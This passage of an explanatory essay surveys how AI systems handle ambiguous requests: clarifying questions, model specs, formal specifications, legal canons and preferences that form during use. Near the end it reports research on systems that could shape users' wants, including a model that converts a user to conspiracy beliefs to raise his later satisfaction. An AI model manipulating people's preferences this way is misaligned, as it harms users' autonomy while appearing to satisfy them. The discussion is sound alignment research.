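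Whether a system can act on more than one reading also depends on the task. It can safely run both film queries, because neither changes the database, but it can't delete someone's old files and also keep them. For the files, it can describe the possible actions and wait for the requester to choose, which amounts to a clarifying question with more detail.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version instructs the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). This is close to the concept of value of information, since a question is most useful when a wrong assumption would change what the system should do.

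In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* added that agents with underspecified instructions should fill in details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. Filling in details makes sense for an agent that works unattended, since a question asked overnight could stop the job until morning. Controlling side effects is also the reason for moving files to the trash instead of erasing them.

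The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent as one of five core values and calls for models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. The subsection gives more weight to the second view, that the system should infer the goal from context. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and concluded that they are similar in philosophy and practice.

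These documents describe how the models should behave, which may differ from what they do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures, and aims for a model that understands its situation well enough to work out any rules for itself. Under this approach, a model given an unclear request would weigh the likely readings, the harm of a mistake and the burden of asking. This is more flexible than a fixed rule such as "ask before every deletion", but it depends more on the model noticing that there is something to ask about.

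### Objections to asking

Every question takes some of the requester's attention. Bansal and colleagues imagine an email assistant that keeps asking about tone, length and recipients after the user has made these preferences clear. They suggest using context first. For example, if a researcher asks for top papers by "Peter Clark", the system could choose the Peter Clark in the researcher's field instead of asking which one.

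Better questions can reduce the burden on users, but the number of questions measures only part of that burden. In the image study by M R and colleagues, participants answered an average of 2.8 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one. Rounds with the trained assistant were also shorter, at about 440 seconds compared with 534. But its questions were about 21 words longer and people gave longer answers, so the average conversation was 267 words, compared with 195. Some people might prefer to answer more questions if each one is quick and undemanding.

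Requesters also may not know the answer, and some have no settled goal. Participants in the image study could check the photograph when unsure, but someone who asks for a tidy downloads folder has no picture of the intended result to check. Kobalczyk and colleagues note that people may answer incorrectly or say "I don't know", but leave this out of their model for simplicity.

In the downloads example, if 30 percent of requesters, whatever their goal, answer "Do you want anything removed?" with "I don't know", the system's chance of doing the right thing rises to only 0.675 instead of 0.75. Wrong answers do more harm, because the chance is also 0.675 if everyone answers yes or no and just 10 percent get it wrong. Requesters who aren't sure should therefore be able to say so, since a system that insists on a yes or no may end up worse informed.

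Another objection is that models seldom ask. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found in conversation logs that language models were three times less likely than people to initiate clarification. Newer evidence is similar. In the block-stacking test by Bila and colleagues, none of the three leading models asked many more questions of the speaker whose omissions were misleading. M R and colleagues also report that their untrained model rarely asked anything when it had the choice.

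Kobalczyk and colleagues suspect that training text contains few clarifying questions. If so, models can probably learn to ask, and the improvement from 27.7 to 78.2 percent supports this. But when the trained assistants could choose when to stop asking, they still stopped too early, so deciding when to ask is harder than deciding what to ask.

Spreading a task over several messages can make a model do worse. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. Performance fell by an average of 39 percent across six kinds of task. The models tended to attempt a solution early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and rely too heavily on that first attempt. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, the models did almost as well as with the original instructions.

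Clarifying questions also spread a request over several messages, but more turns helped in the programming tests by Kobalczyk and colleagues. With questions chosen by information gain, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on HumanEval rose from 45 percent to 67 after one answer, and then to 78, 82 and 86. The image study from 2026 also found its clearest benefits after three to five answers.

The difference may be that both these methods finish collecting information before committing to a solution. Kobalczyk and colleagues add each answer to the requirements and generate new programs from the full list, while the image assistant writes its description only after the last answer. The studies used different tasks and models, so this comparison is only suggestive. If it is right, a system should ask its questions first, then start work from the request and answers combined. That is harder for an agent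 that discovers the ambiguity after sorting half the folder.

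## Fourth view: exact goals need formal or rule-governed language

The answer to a clarifying question is usually in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous too. On the fourth view, a requester with an exact goal should state it in a formal language, where fixed rules give each expression one meaning. Failing that, the requester and the system should at least share rules for reading English.

### Dijkstra's objection to programming in English

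The computer scientist Dijkstra (1978) argued in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* that changing an interface can leave both sides with more work, because communicating across it is work too. He was responding to proposals in the 1970s for machines that would take instructions in their users' native languages. Their proponents expected users to have less to do because the machine would do more.

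He also argued that formal texts are "an amazingly effective tool for ruling out all sorts of nonsense" because they have to follow a few simple rules. Nonsense is easy to miss in English. For example, "Put each file in exactly one subfolder, with invoices under both Taxes and Clients" sounds sensible, but no system can do it if there are any invoices. If the requester wrote both conditions in logic, a program could find the contradiction.

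Dijkstra's historical evidence comes from mathematics. He claims that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that the modern world could emerge only with the symbols of Viète, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. This is a good reason to use symbols for long chains of reasoning but a weaker reason to use them for requests, because someone who wants a tidy folder only has to convey that goal, not calculate with it.

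Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to make as to use. Companies have since made them, and *On Natural Language Programming* (Syme, 2025) argues that well-written natural language is now enough to guide computers through useful tasks repeatedly. But Dijkstra may still be right that such machines are hard to use when the goal is exact.

### Task specificity

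Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, turn this idea into a theorem about the length of a request. They treat a task as a set of constraints on the output, and any output that meets all of them is acceptable. Some constraints are explicit in the wording, and others are implicit, meaning the requester expects the system to meet them without being told. Someone who types "sort my downloads into subfolders" states one constraint and takes others for granted, such as that no files will be lost.

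They describe a request in English as a chain:

Y → T → U → Ŷ

Y is the particular output the requester envisions, such as one exact arrangement of the files. T is the task, which allows every acceptable arrangement. U is the wording, and Ŷ is the system's result. The requester drops details that don't matter in the first step and details that the system should infer in the second. By the data processing inequality, the result can't contain more information about Y than the wording does, apart from what context adds. On the formal route, the requester skips the middle steps and writes the output directly, for instance as program code. (The model assumes that the requester envisions a particular output, which the fifth view disputes.)

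Task specificity, σ, is the smallest amount of information about Y that the result must contain to be acceptable almost every time. If there are 1,024 equally likely outputs and 64 of them are acceptable for any task, the specificity is log₂(1024/64) = 4 bits. "Generate a poem" has low specificity. A request to reproduce one particular image has the maximum specificity, H(Y), because only that image is acceptable.

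### The translation gap and the crossover

English is used for every subject, so its short and common expressions don't match what is common in any one domain. Bananas in pictures are typically yellow, for example, but people rarely write "yellow banana" because readers already assume the color. If half of the outputs in some domain share a feature, an ideal code for that domain uses 1 bit to mention it. A code that fits English, where the same feature might come up one time in eight, uses 3 bits.

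The translation gap, Δ_trans, is the average number of extra bits needed to describe an output in English rather than in an ideal code for its domain. It is the KL divergence between the two distributions, the same measure that Mguni and colleagues used for the pain scale. Wagner and colleagues show that the average gap is larger when one language has to cover more dissimilar domains.

The theorem then takes four steps:

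1. To reach specificity σ, the wording must carry at least σ bits about the envisioned output.
2. Expressing them in English adds the translation gap, so an English request takes at least σ + Δ_trans bits.
3. A formal text describes the whole output, however much of it matters. Its length is H(Y) + R_formal, where R_formal is redundancy, the length beyond the theoretical minimum.
4. English can therefore be shorter only if σ + Δ_trans < H(Y) + R_formal, which means that σ has to be below

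σ* = H(Y) + R_formal − Δ_trans

Suppose H(Y) is 100 bits, the redundancy is 20 and the translation gap is 50. The crossover, σ*, is then at 70 bits:

| Task specificity | English request | Formal text |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | at least 80 bits | 120 bits |
| 70 bits | at least 120 bits | 120 bits |
| 90 bits | at least 140 bits | 120 bits |

A color image of 250 by 250 pixels takes 1.5 million bits, so a requester with a 32-character alphabet would need at least 300,000 characters, about the length of a novel, to single out one of all possible images. Most of those images are noise that nobody wants, so a realistic request would need fewer characters. But an artist who has an exact picture in mind will still do better to draw it than to describe it.

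Wagner and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues of people using the image generator Midjourney. Over repeated attempts, their prompts became longer and used more terms that the model responds to well, such as "4k". This finding fits the theory, but the study doesn't test the crossover because it doesn't compare the effort of prompting with the effort of drawing the same picture.

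### Problems with the theorem

The theorem gives only a minimum length for English. A 30-bit task needs at least 80 bits of English, but it might take 200, and then the formal text would be shorter. So the theorem determines which text is shorter only at or above the crossover.

Even the minimum is doubtful for loose tasks. If any output is acceptable, σ is zero, but the formula still gives a minimum of 50 bits of English. The translation gap is the overhead of describing a whole output, and the proof adds all of it to a partial description. If the overhead instead grew in proportion to the amount described, the 30-bit task would need at least 45 bits, and the crossover would be at 80 rather than the formula's 70.

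A crossover also requires the formal language to have less redundancy than the translation gap. If the redundancy were 60 bits, σ* would be 110, and no task in the example can have a specificity above 100. Wagner and colleagues expect specialized languages to meet this condition, but they note that some formal languages are more redundant than English.

Length is also a poor measure of effort. Someone who has never programmed can type a long paragraph in a minute but may need months to learn to write a short program. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that learning and mental effort may raise the crossover, but say that this shouldn't eliminate it. In the example, though, the crossover could easily disappear. If a formal bit takes more than 1.25 times as much effort as an English one, the formal text takes more effort than 150 English bits, while the minimum for English never exceeds 150.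 The theorem then doesn't show that the formal text takes less effort for any task. On the other hand, the theorem assumes that the first attempt succeeds, and every correction adds to the effort of using English.

The biggest problem is the assumption that a formal text completely determines the output. "The output is in increasing order and contains the same items as the input" would have one exact meaning in logic, but many programs satisfy it. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) treats a formal specification as a set of programs that should include every program the user would accept. Wagner and colleagues grant in a footnote that a formal expression may denote a set, but their cost formula doesn't account for this.

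Suppose a specification language could express only the σ bits that matter, with the same 20 bits of redundancy. The 30-bit task would then take 50 bits, compared with at least 80 in English, and the formal text would be shorter for every task. The theorem therefore addresses whether to describe an output or make it yourself. It has little bearing on formal specifications, which are the more realistic alternative for someone who wants an AI system to do the work.

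### Translating a command into temporal logic

Requesters don't have to write logic themselves if a system can translate their English. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, do this for robot commands. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for conditions on how something, such as a robot's position, changes over time. One of their commands is "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", which has two translations:

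- F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A)
- F[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A

F[0,10] means "at some time in the first 10 seconds" and G[0,10] means "throughout the first 10 seconds". The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". In the first formula, "while avoiding A" applies only to reaching C, so the robot may drive through A on its way to B. In the second, the robot has to stay out of A whether it goes to B or C.

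A translator that returns only one of these has chosen a reading, and the requester may not notice because the formula looks precise. Fushimi and colleagues' proposed method keeps both. A parser produces up to 40 grammatical analyses of the sentence, and templates turn each one into a logical formula. The system then merges equivalent formulas and adds up their scores.

They tried it on 12 sentences. The method produced one formula for each of the seven unambiguous sentences and a total of 14 for the five ambiguous ones, which matched all the readings the researchers had identified by hand. ChatGPT, with one fixed prompt, found 11 of the 14. Its errors were mostly about when the robot has to start avoiding A. This was a small test on the kinds of sentence the templates were designed for, and the method can't yet properly handle commands that don't mention times.

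The scores also show that grammar reveals little about the goal. For a command to reach B and then C while avoiding A, the method gives a score of 99 percent to the reading in which the robot must avoid A only after it reaches B. But anyone who knew that A was an open stairwell would take the command to mean that the robot must avoid A the whole time. The system therefore still needs context, or it can show the requester the possible routes, as Fushimi and colleagues suggest.

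### Exact specifications of the wrong goal

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose formal specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. A verifier, which is software that proves whether a program meets a specification, would accept this program. The specification is exact, but it omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input.

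In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title phrase to mean translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. These range from single tests, such as the correct output for one input list, to full logical specifications. The specifications themselves are hard to check because, as Lahiri points out, only the user can ultimately say whether they are right.

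A few examples of correct behavior make part of the check automatic. A specification is sound if it accepts correct outputs and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. The checker confirms that the specification accepts the correct examples, then alters their outputs and tests whether the specification rejects the altered ones. In one case, the automated check found a mistake in a specification that expert reviewers had rated "strong". The specification was for finding the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, but didn't require every shared element to be in the result, so an empty list would again have passed.

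TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, gets these examples from the user. It generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. For "Find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. If the user says no, that rules out every program that keeps repeated elements. In a small study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 84 percent of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40 percent without it. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) similarly recommends showing examples to experts in the subject, who can spot errors without reading the logic. In practice, the fourth view often relies on the third view's questions.

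Amster and colleagues try to check specifications without the user. One model translates the specification back into English without access to the original requirement, so it can't just repeat it. A second model compares the translation with the original. In one test, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array, but the translation described removing the last element, which exposed the error.

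They tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. Their score averages the share of correct specifications accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected. The method scored 88 to 93 percent. A single model given both texts scored 80 to 84 percent, or 83 to 89 percent when also given guidance on what to look for. The advantage may not last as models improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91 to 95 percent alone and gained at most 4 points from a variant of the method.

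This kind of check also can't resolve ambiguity in the requirement. In the `remove_duplicates` exercise from the third view, a specification of either reading could be judged faithful to the wording.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, report more discouraging results. They gave models programming problems with 1,403 human-written programs, 903 of them incorrect, and asked for specifications without saying which programs were wrong. An incorrect program should fail verification against a faithful specification, but some passed against the models' specifications, either because the specification was too weak to expose the bug or because the model had copied the program's faulty behavior into it. More elaborate prompting didn't fully fix this.

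The specifications also predicted less well than HoarePrompt whether a program met its requirement. In HoarePrompt, a model reasons about the program step by step in ordinary language. So a formal specification isn't necessarily more reliable when a model has to write it.

### Structured prompts

A less demanding option is to keep English but organize it into a structured prompt, with separate fields for details such as purpose, audience and tone. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (Peng, 2026) compared three templates on 60 writing and analysis tasks, in three languages and with three models. Another AI model then rated each output from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the user's likely intent.

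One-sentence prompts averaged 4.46, and the three templates averaged 4.93 to 4.98. But one of the templates averaged only 4.14 when Peng supplied it as raw JSON, a data format for computer programs. The templates' benefit therefore didn't come from more formal notation.

These figures are weak evidence of whether the systems found the right goal. The templates scored so close to the maximum that differences between them could hardly show. More importantly, the judge saw only the original task description and had to guess the intent from it, so a requester's unusual goal couldn't have affected the score. For one template, an AI filled in eight fields from the same one-sentence description. Under the information limit described in the first view, this can't add anything about what a particular requester wants, although it can lead to a more thorough answer.

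Peng also had 50 people try this on tasks of their own. Their satisfaction averaged 3.16 out of 5 with a one-sentence prompt, 3.66 with the AI's expanded version, and 4.04 after they edited it. The editing step is most relevant here because that is when people add information about their goals. An expanded prompt gives them assumptions to correct, which is easier than thinking of every detail from scratch. However, everyone tried the three versions in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement, and Peng works for the company whose platform expanded the prompts.

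### Rules of interpretation from law

Templates prompt people for more details but don't settle how the system should interpret those details. Courts have the same problem with statutes and use conventions called canons of construction to narrow the possible readings. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 such strategies on rules for AI behavior. For example, a narrow strategy stays close to the literal text, while a broad one follows the rule's purpose.

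Five open models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Giving all five models the same strategy usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, but the best strategies varied by rule.

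He and colleagues also had a model rewrite ambiguous rules until different strategies led to the same judgment. Disagreement, measured as the entropy of the judgments, fell from 0.413 to 0.033 when the model rewrote "minimize overall threats to humanity" as "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". Henderson (2025), in *Building Better Rules and Finding Shallow Alignment in AI Agents*, describes checking rules for ambiguity as linting, after the tools that flag suspicious lines of code.

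But a rewrite can reduce disagreement by changing the rule. One rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. The revision only forbids promoting or condoning them, and disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the revised rule, but it does nothing to oppose torture. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change of meaning in the selected revisions, though this one seems to make one. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may still not match what the rule's author intended.

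The same applies to conventions for ordinary requests. A rule that an adjective covers only the first noun after it would give "Delete the old invoices and receipts" a single reading, but a requester who didn't know the rule could lose yesterday's receipts. Conventions work best when both sides know them. Since many requesters won't, a good convention should also favor the less damaging reading.

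### The case for leaving things open

*What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?* (Syme, 2025) compares programming in natural language to constraint programming, in which a person states the conditions a solution must meet and the computer finds one. Syme thinks much of what people call ambiguity is useful generality, and that programming well in natural language often means specifying less. Brooker (2025) accepts Dijkstra's points about ambiguity and the power of symbols, but also thinks most programs don't need a precise specification.

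General instructions are especially useful in situations nobody foresaw. Suppose a requester tells an agent to keep any document they might need for their taxes. A formal rule that lists invoices and bank statements would miss a letter about a tax credit introduced next year. The English instruction covers the letter, as long as the agent can recognize what it is for.

Lawmakers sometimes choose broad standards for the same reason. He et al. point out that the value of such standards depends on institutions that guard against misinterpretation, and that AI systems lack comparable safeguards. A requester can provide some of that protection by reviewing the documents before the agent throws them away, but nobody provides it when the agent works unattended.

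Syme's argument doesn't cover every ambiguity, though. A requester who writes "Finalize the email to the landlord" gains nothing from leaving open whether to save the email or send it. The vague wording of "might need for my taxes" is useful because the requester wants the agent to use its judgment about each document.

Wagner and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of language, using each for the parts of a task it suits. A requester could set an exact filter for files last modified before January 1, 2026, and add in English, "but keep anything I might need for my taxes". The filter determines exactly which files are old enough to delete, so the agent only has to judge, or ask, which of those the requester might need for taxes.

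## Fifth view: the requester may have no settled goal

On the fifth view, people often start with only a rough idea of their goal and work out what they want by looking at results. For example, someone who tells an agent to keep anything they might need for their taxes may not know which documents those are, so an agent that asks may get only a guess. The other four views disagree about how a goal gets from the requester to the system, but they all assume that the requester has one before choosing the words.

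If the requester has no settled goal, the missing bits need another explanation, because H(G|E) makes sense only if there is a goal to be uncertain about. Even a better listener can't infer a goal the requester hasn't chosen, and the requester may be unable to answer a clarifying question.

### The ladder of specification

Wagner and colleagues arrange requests on a "ladder of specification" by how much the words leave open and why. Overspecification adds redundant detail, as in "a cat, not a dog". Full specification states every relevant detail, as program code does. In pragmatic underspecification, the requester wants more than the words express. In indifferent underspecification, the requester would accept any outcome the words allow.

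Pragmatic underspecification covers three situations: a clear intention that the requester leaves unsaid, a latent preference that the requester discovers only on seeing results, and delegation, where the requester trusts the system to choose well. Suppose four people type "sort my downloads into subfolders" without specifying which subfolders:

| Why the requester left it out | What the requester wants | Suitable response |
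|---|---|---|
| Clear intention | One folder per client, as in their other folders | Copy the other folders, or ask |
| Latent preference | Not sure yet, but will dislike folders by file type on seeing them | Try two or three schemes on a few files and show the results |
| Delegation | Whatever a sensible assistant would choose | Choose carefully, without asking |
| Indifference | A shorter list of files on the screen | Use the quickest scheme |

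The system should resolve ambiguity before acting only when the requester has a clear intention. A requester with a latent preference has no answer to give yet, so the system has to help them form one. Asking someone who delegated the decision hands it back to them against their wishes, and asking someone who is indifferent wastes their time, because every answer suits them equally well.

Wagner and colleagues say that indifference gives the system strong autonomy, meaning full discretion, while delegation gives it only weak autonomy, because it must still serve the requester's interests. The difference between the two is small. One of their examples of indifference is "use any reasonable color scheme", but "reasonable" presumably rules out yellow text on a white background. Most indifference probably has limits like this.

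The four people also typed the same words, so the system has to tell them apart by other evidence, such as how they organize their other folders. Their own account may not settle it, because someone who says "I don't care how" is predicting their reaction to a result they haven't seen. That prediction may be wrong, which is a good reason to make the sorting easy to undo.

### Useful ambiguity in software requirements

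Requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a piece of software should do, often treats ambiguity as a defect. Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues, in *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering*, argue that it can also be useful. One of their examples is "The system shall delete the user and send the notification within a month." A month could be 30 days, 31 days or the time until the same date next month. If the customer doesn't mind which, the programmer is free to choose 30 days. They call this kind of ambiguity abstraction. The requirement also omits the text of the notification, which they call absence. Someone has to supply that text because the finished software must send something.

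Whether an ambiguity does harm depends partly on who notices it. If both the writer of the request and the programmer reading it notice, the programmer can safely pick any reading. If only the writer notices, the programmer may needlessly build a full calendar with leap years. If only the programmer notices, they may wrongly assume that every reading is acceptable. If neither notices, the software will be right only by luck.

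This analysis assumes that a writer who notices an ambiguity would accept any reading of it, which isn't always true of requests to AI systems. A person in a hurry may know that "clean up my downloads" is vague, want one particular thing, and trust the system to work it out. So even when a request is deliberately vague, the requester may not accept everything the words allow.

### Goals that form during the exchange

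The way people revise their prompts offers some early evidence for this view. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) groups prompts that people sent to Midjourney in early 2023 into 107,051 threads, each a series of attempts at one image. One thread begins with a logo of a walking tiger. By the fourth prompt, the tiger is running and jumping with its mouth open, in gold and black.

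The study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues is compatible with the fifth view but gives it little support. This person may have wanted a jumping tiger all along or got the idea from the second picture, and the record would be the same either way. Don-Yehiya and colleagues assumed that each thread had a single target image. They attribute the changes to users adding details they had left out and learning which phrasing Midjourney handles well, and they found evidence for both. The effects were also small. Prompts whose images people chose to enlarge averaged 16.7 words, compared with 14.8 for the rest.

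In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed goals changing more directly. They asked nine people who build products with language models to set criteria for a model that extracted names from tweets, and to grade its outputs as good or bad. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing the outputs they wanted only most items to be. Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for this process, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading.

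However, the participants may have changed "all" to "most" because the model couldn't meet the stricter standard, rather than because they had discovered what they wanted. The researchers had also supplied the task, so the participants had less reason than usual to arrive with firm goals. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, but their study didn't test this.

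*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) builds on the idea with Attune, a tool that derives scoring criteria from outputs instead of requiring users to state them first. Other research suggests that some apparent drift is noise. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance. Individual ratings were only moderately consistent (reliability was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the relative importance of originality, feasibility and the other criteria stayed stable. They calculated that one person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before a change of mind could be inferred with confidence, so a system that treated every revised rating as a new goal would mostly be responding to noise.

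*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method designed for users whose goals form late. In its example, a person wants a personal essay with a "unique tone" but can't answer when the assistant asks which tone. The person finds one draft too emotional and the next too distant. They realize only after several more turns that they want the essay to be personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

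The method uses simulated users whose wishes form a tree, from general to specific, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat. A user who has only got as far as "pet" can't answer "What type of pet?" but will recognize the cat in a draft. The training rewards a model for each wish it uncovers. On creative writing, it raised a small Qwen model's score from 35 to 45 percent. The score is roughly the share of reachable wishes uncovered within five turns. A Llama model did worse when the researchers only instructed it to help users discover what they wanted, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. The simulator's design partly explains this failure, since it doesn't allow users to answer such questions.

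Kim and colleagues also tested the method on 75 people doing writing tasks. Of those who used the trained model, 84 percent rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the untrained one. Each group had about 25 people, so the difference is one person. Only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a genuine reversal of preference, which suggests that a first request is usually a sound, if incomplete, guide to what the person wants.

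### Constructed preferences

In the simulations, the user already wanted a cat and only had to notice it. But Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews psychological evidence that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and that the way of asking affects what they construct.

Lichtenstein and Slovic offered two bets to people in a Las Vegas casino. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people had to name a selling price for each bet, 88 percent put a higher price on the long shot. So did 87 percent of those who had just chosen the safer bet. Slovic explains that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it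 imprecisely, but rely more on the probabilities when they choose.

Economists tried to eliminate these reversals with better incentives and clearer instructions, but mostly failed. They succeeded in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A person who tidies a downloads folder once a year gets little such practice.

A travel assistant could run into the same problem if it asks how much a traveler would pay for each of two flights. It may infer a preference that the traveler would contradict when choosing between them. On this account, a clarifying question can help create the answer it receives. However, the casino bets had the same average value, so there was little reason to prefer either. The experiment is much weaker evidence about cases where one outcome is far worse, such as losing the only copy of a thesis, because people don't need to be asked questions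 to form a preference in those cases.

### Quine and Kripke on meaning

Two philosophical arguments raise a more radical doubt: even a requester with a firm intention may not mean one definite thing.

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", because the two are always present together. With adjustments elsewhere in the translation, either could fit everything the speaker says and does. Quine's thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, is that rival translations of a whole language could fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, with no fact about which is right. Applied to requests, this would mean that several descriptions of the requester's goal fit the words equally well and there is no single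 goal behind them.

In the rabbit case, this makes no practical difference, because a system that deletes every photo of a rabbit also deletes every photo of undetached rabbit parts. Readings that never lead to different actions cause no problem for a system that only has to act.

Kripke (1982), in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, draws from Wittgenstein a skeptical argument about someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's past answers fit both meanings, and the skeptic argues that nothing about the person, including their thoughts and dispositions, makes it true that they meant plus. Kripke reads Wittgenstein as accepting that there is no such fact, but holding that we may still say someone means plus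 if their answers agree with those of their community.

Suppose a requester has told an agent to delete old installers every month, and one month the agent finds a file that is both an installer and a backup. The skeptic would say that what the requester meant earlier didn't settle whether to delete this file. Under the community solution, the agent should do what other people would accept as following the same instruction. That is a reasonable default, although this requester may disagree with everyone else. Writing the instruction in a formal language wouldn't help, because the skeptic can raise the same doubt about its symbols.

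But both arguments apply to language in general. They can't explain why "clean up my downloads" is harder to follow than "delete report.pdf", so they don't help much in deciding when a system should ask for clarification.

### Knowing a wrong result on sight

People can often tell at once that a result is wrong, even if they couldn't have described the right one. Someone who opens their downloads folder and finds the files sorted by size will probably object. One participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues said that people "know a bad output when they see it". A person with no goal would have no reason to object, so a requester who objects seems to have had a goal definite enough for the system to miss.

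This is a good reply to the claim that there is no goal before the result, but it shows only that the requester would have rejected some outcomes, not that they had picked one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) offers a way to reconcile the two sides by arguing that people construct preferences from values, norms and reasons. Someone who has never thought about folder schemes may still care about finding invoices quickly, and sorting by size doesn't help with that.

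First reactions can also change. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated AI answers over two weeks, and some changed their ratings after running the code or trying the recipe. A folder scheme that looks fine at first can prove useless within days.

### Goals as sets, and goals that change

The formal models can represent much of this if G is a set of acceptable outcomes, as in Wagner and colleagues' definition of a task. A very specific intention is then a small set, and complete indifference is a set containing everything the words allow.

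Suppose the system can sort files by project, date, type or size. A quarter of requesters accept only project, a quarter accept project or date, a quarter accept anything except size, and a quarter accept anything. The system lacks 2 bits of information about which set a requester has, but it can satisfy everyone by sorting by project. Now suppose that half of requesters accept only project and the other half only date. The system lacks just 1 bit, but it will fail half the time. A better measure than missing bits is therefore the lowest possible failure rate:

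1 − max P(outcome is in G | E, C)

where the maximum is over the outcomes the system could produce. This is 0 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. Overlapping sets also limit the error-floor theorem of Mguni and colleagues, which assumes that no single response serves two tasks well.

Goals that develop need a time index, such as G₁, G₂ and so on. In the model used by Kim and colleagues, the user can state more requirements over time, so the set of outcomes that meet them shrinks from poems about animals to poems about pets to poems about cats. But only the simulated user's knowledge of the tree grows, so Kim and colleagues still assume a prior goal. They acknowledge that real users may start with no direction, which would give the assistant more influence over what those users end up wanting.

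*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) also models a person who is still learning what they like. The person repeatedly asks for one of several options, and a robot decides which to carry out. The robot sees the requests but not how much the person enjoyed the results. If it always carries out the most frequent request, assuming the person already knows which option is best, the two can get stuck on a worse option forever. For example, a person who tried sorting by date and found it tolerable might never see sorting by project. The robot can avoid this if it keeps trying every option, but less and less often, and if the person most often asks for whatever has worked best so far.

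*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models goals that change, partly in response to what the system does. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values this at −100 at first, but once it has turned him into a believer, he values it at +100 each time. Over three rounds, a system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it converts him. A system that always uses his initial preferences would leave him alone, but if Bob had started as a believer, it would keep showing him the theories. The paper compares eight such objectives and finds that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system would often do nothing.

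*Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system can satisfy people's expressed preferences by shaping what they come to want. Satisfaction alone therefore can't reveal this kind of influence. For example, if an assistant always sorted files by type, its users might eventually start asking for that.

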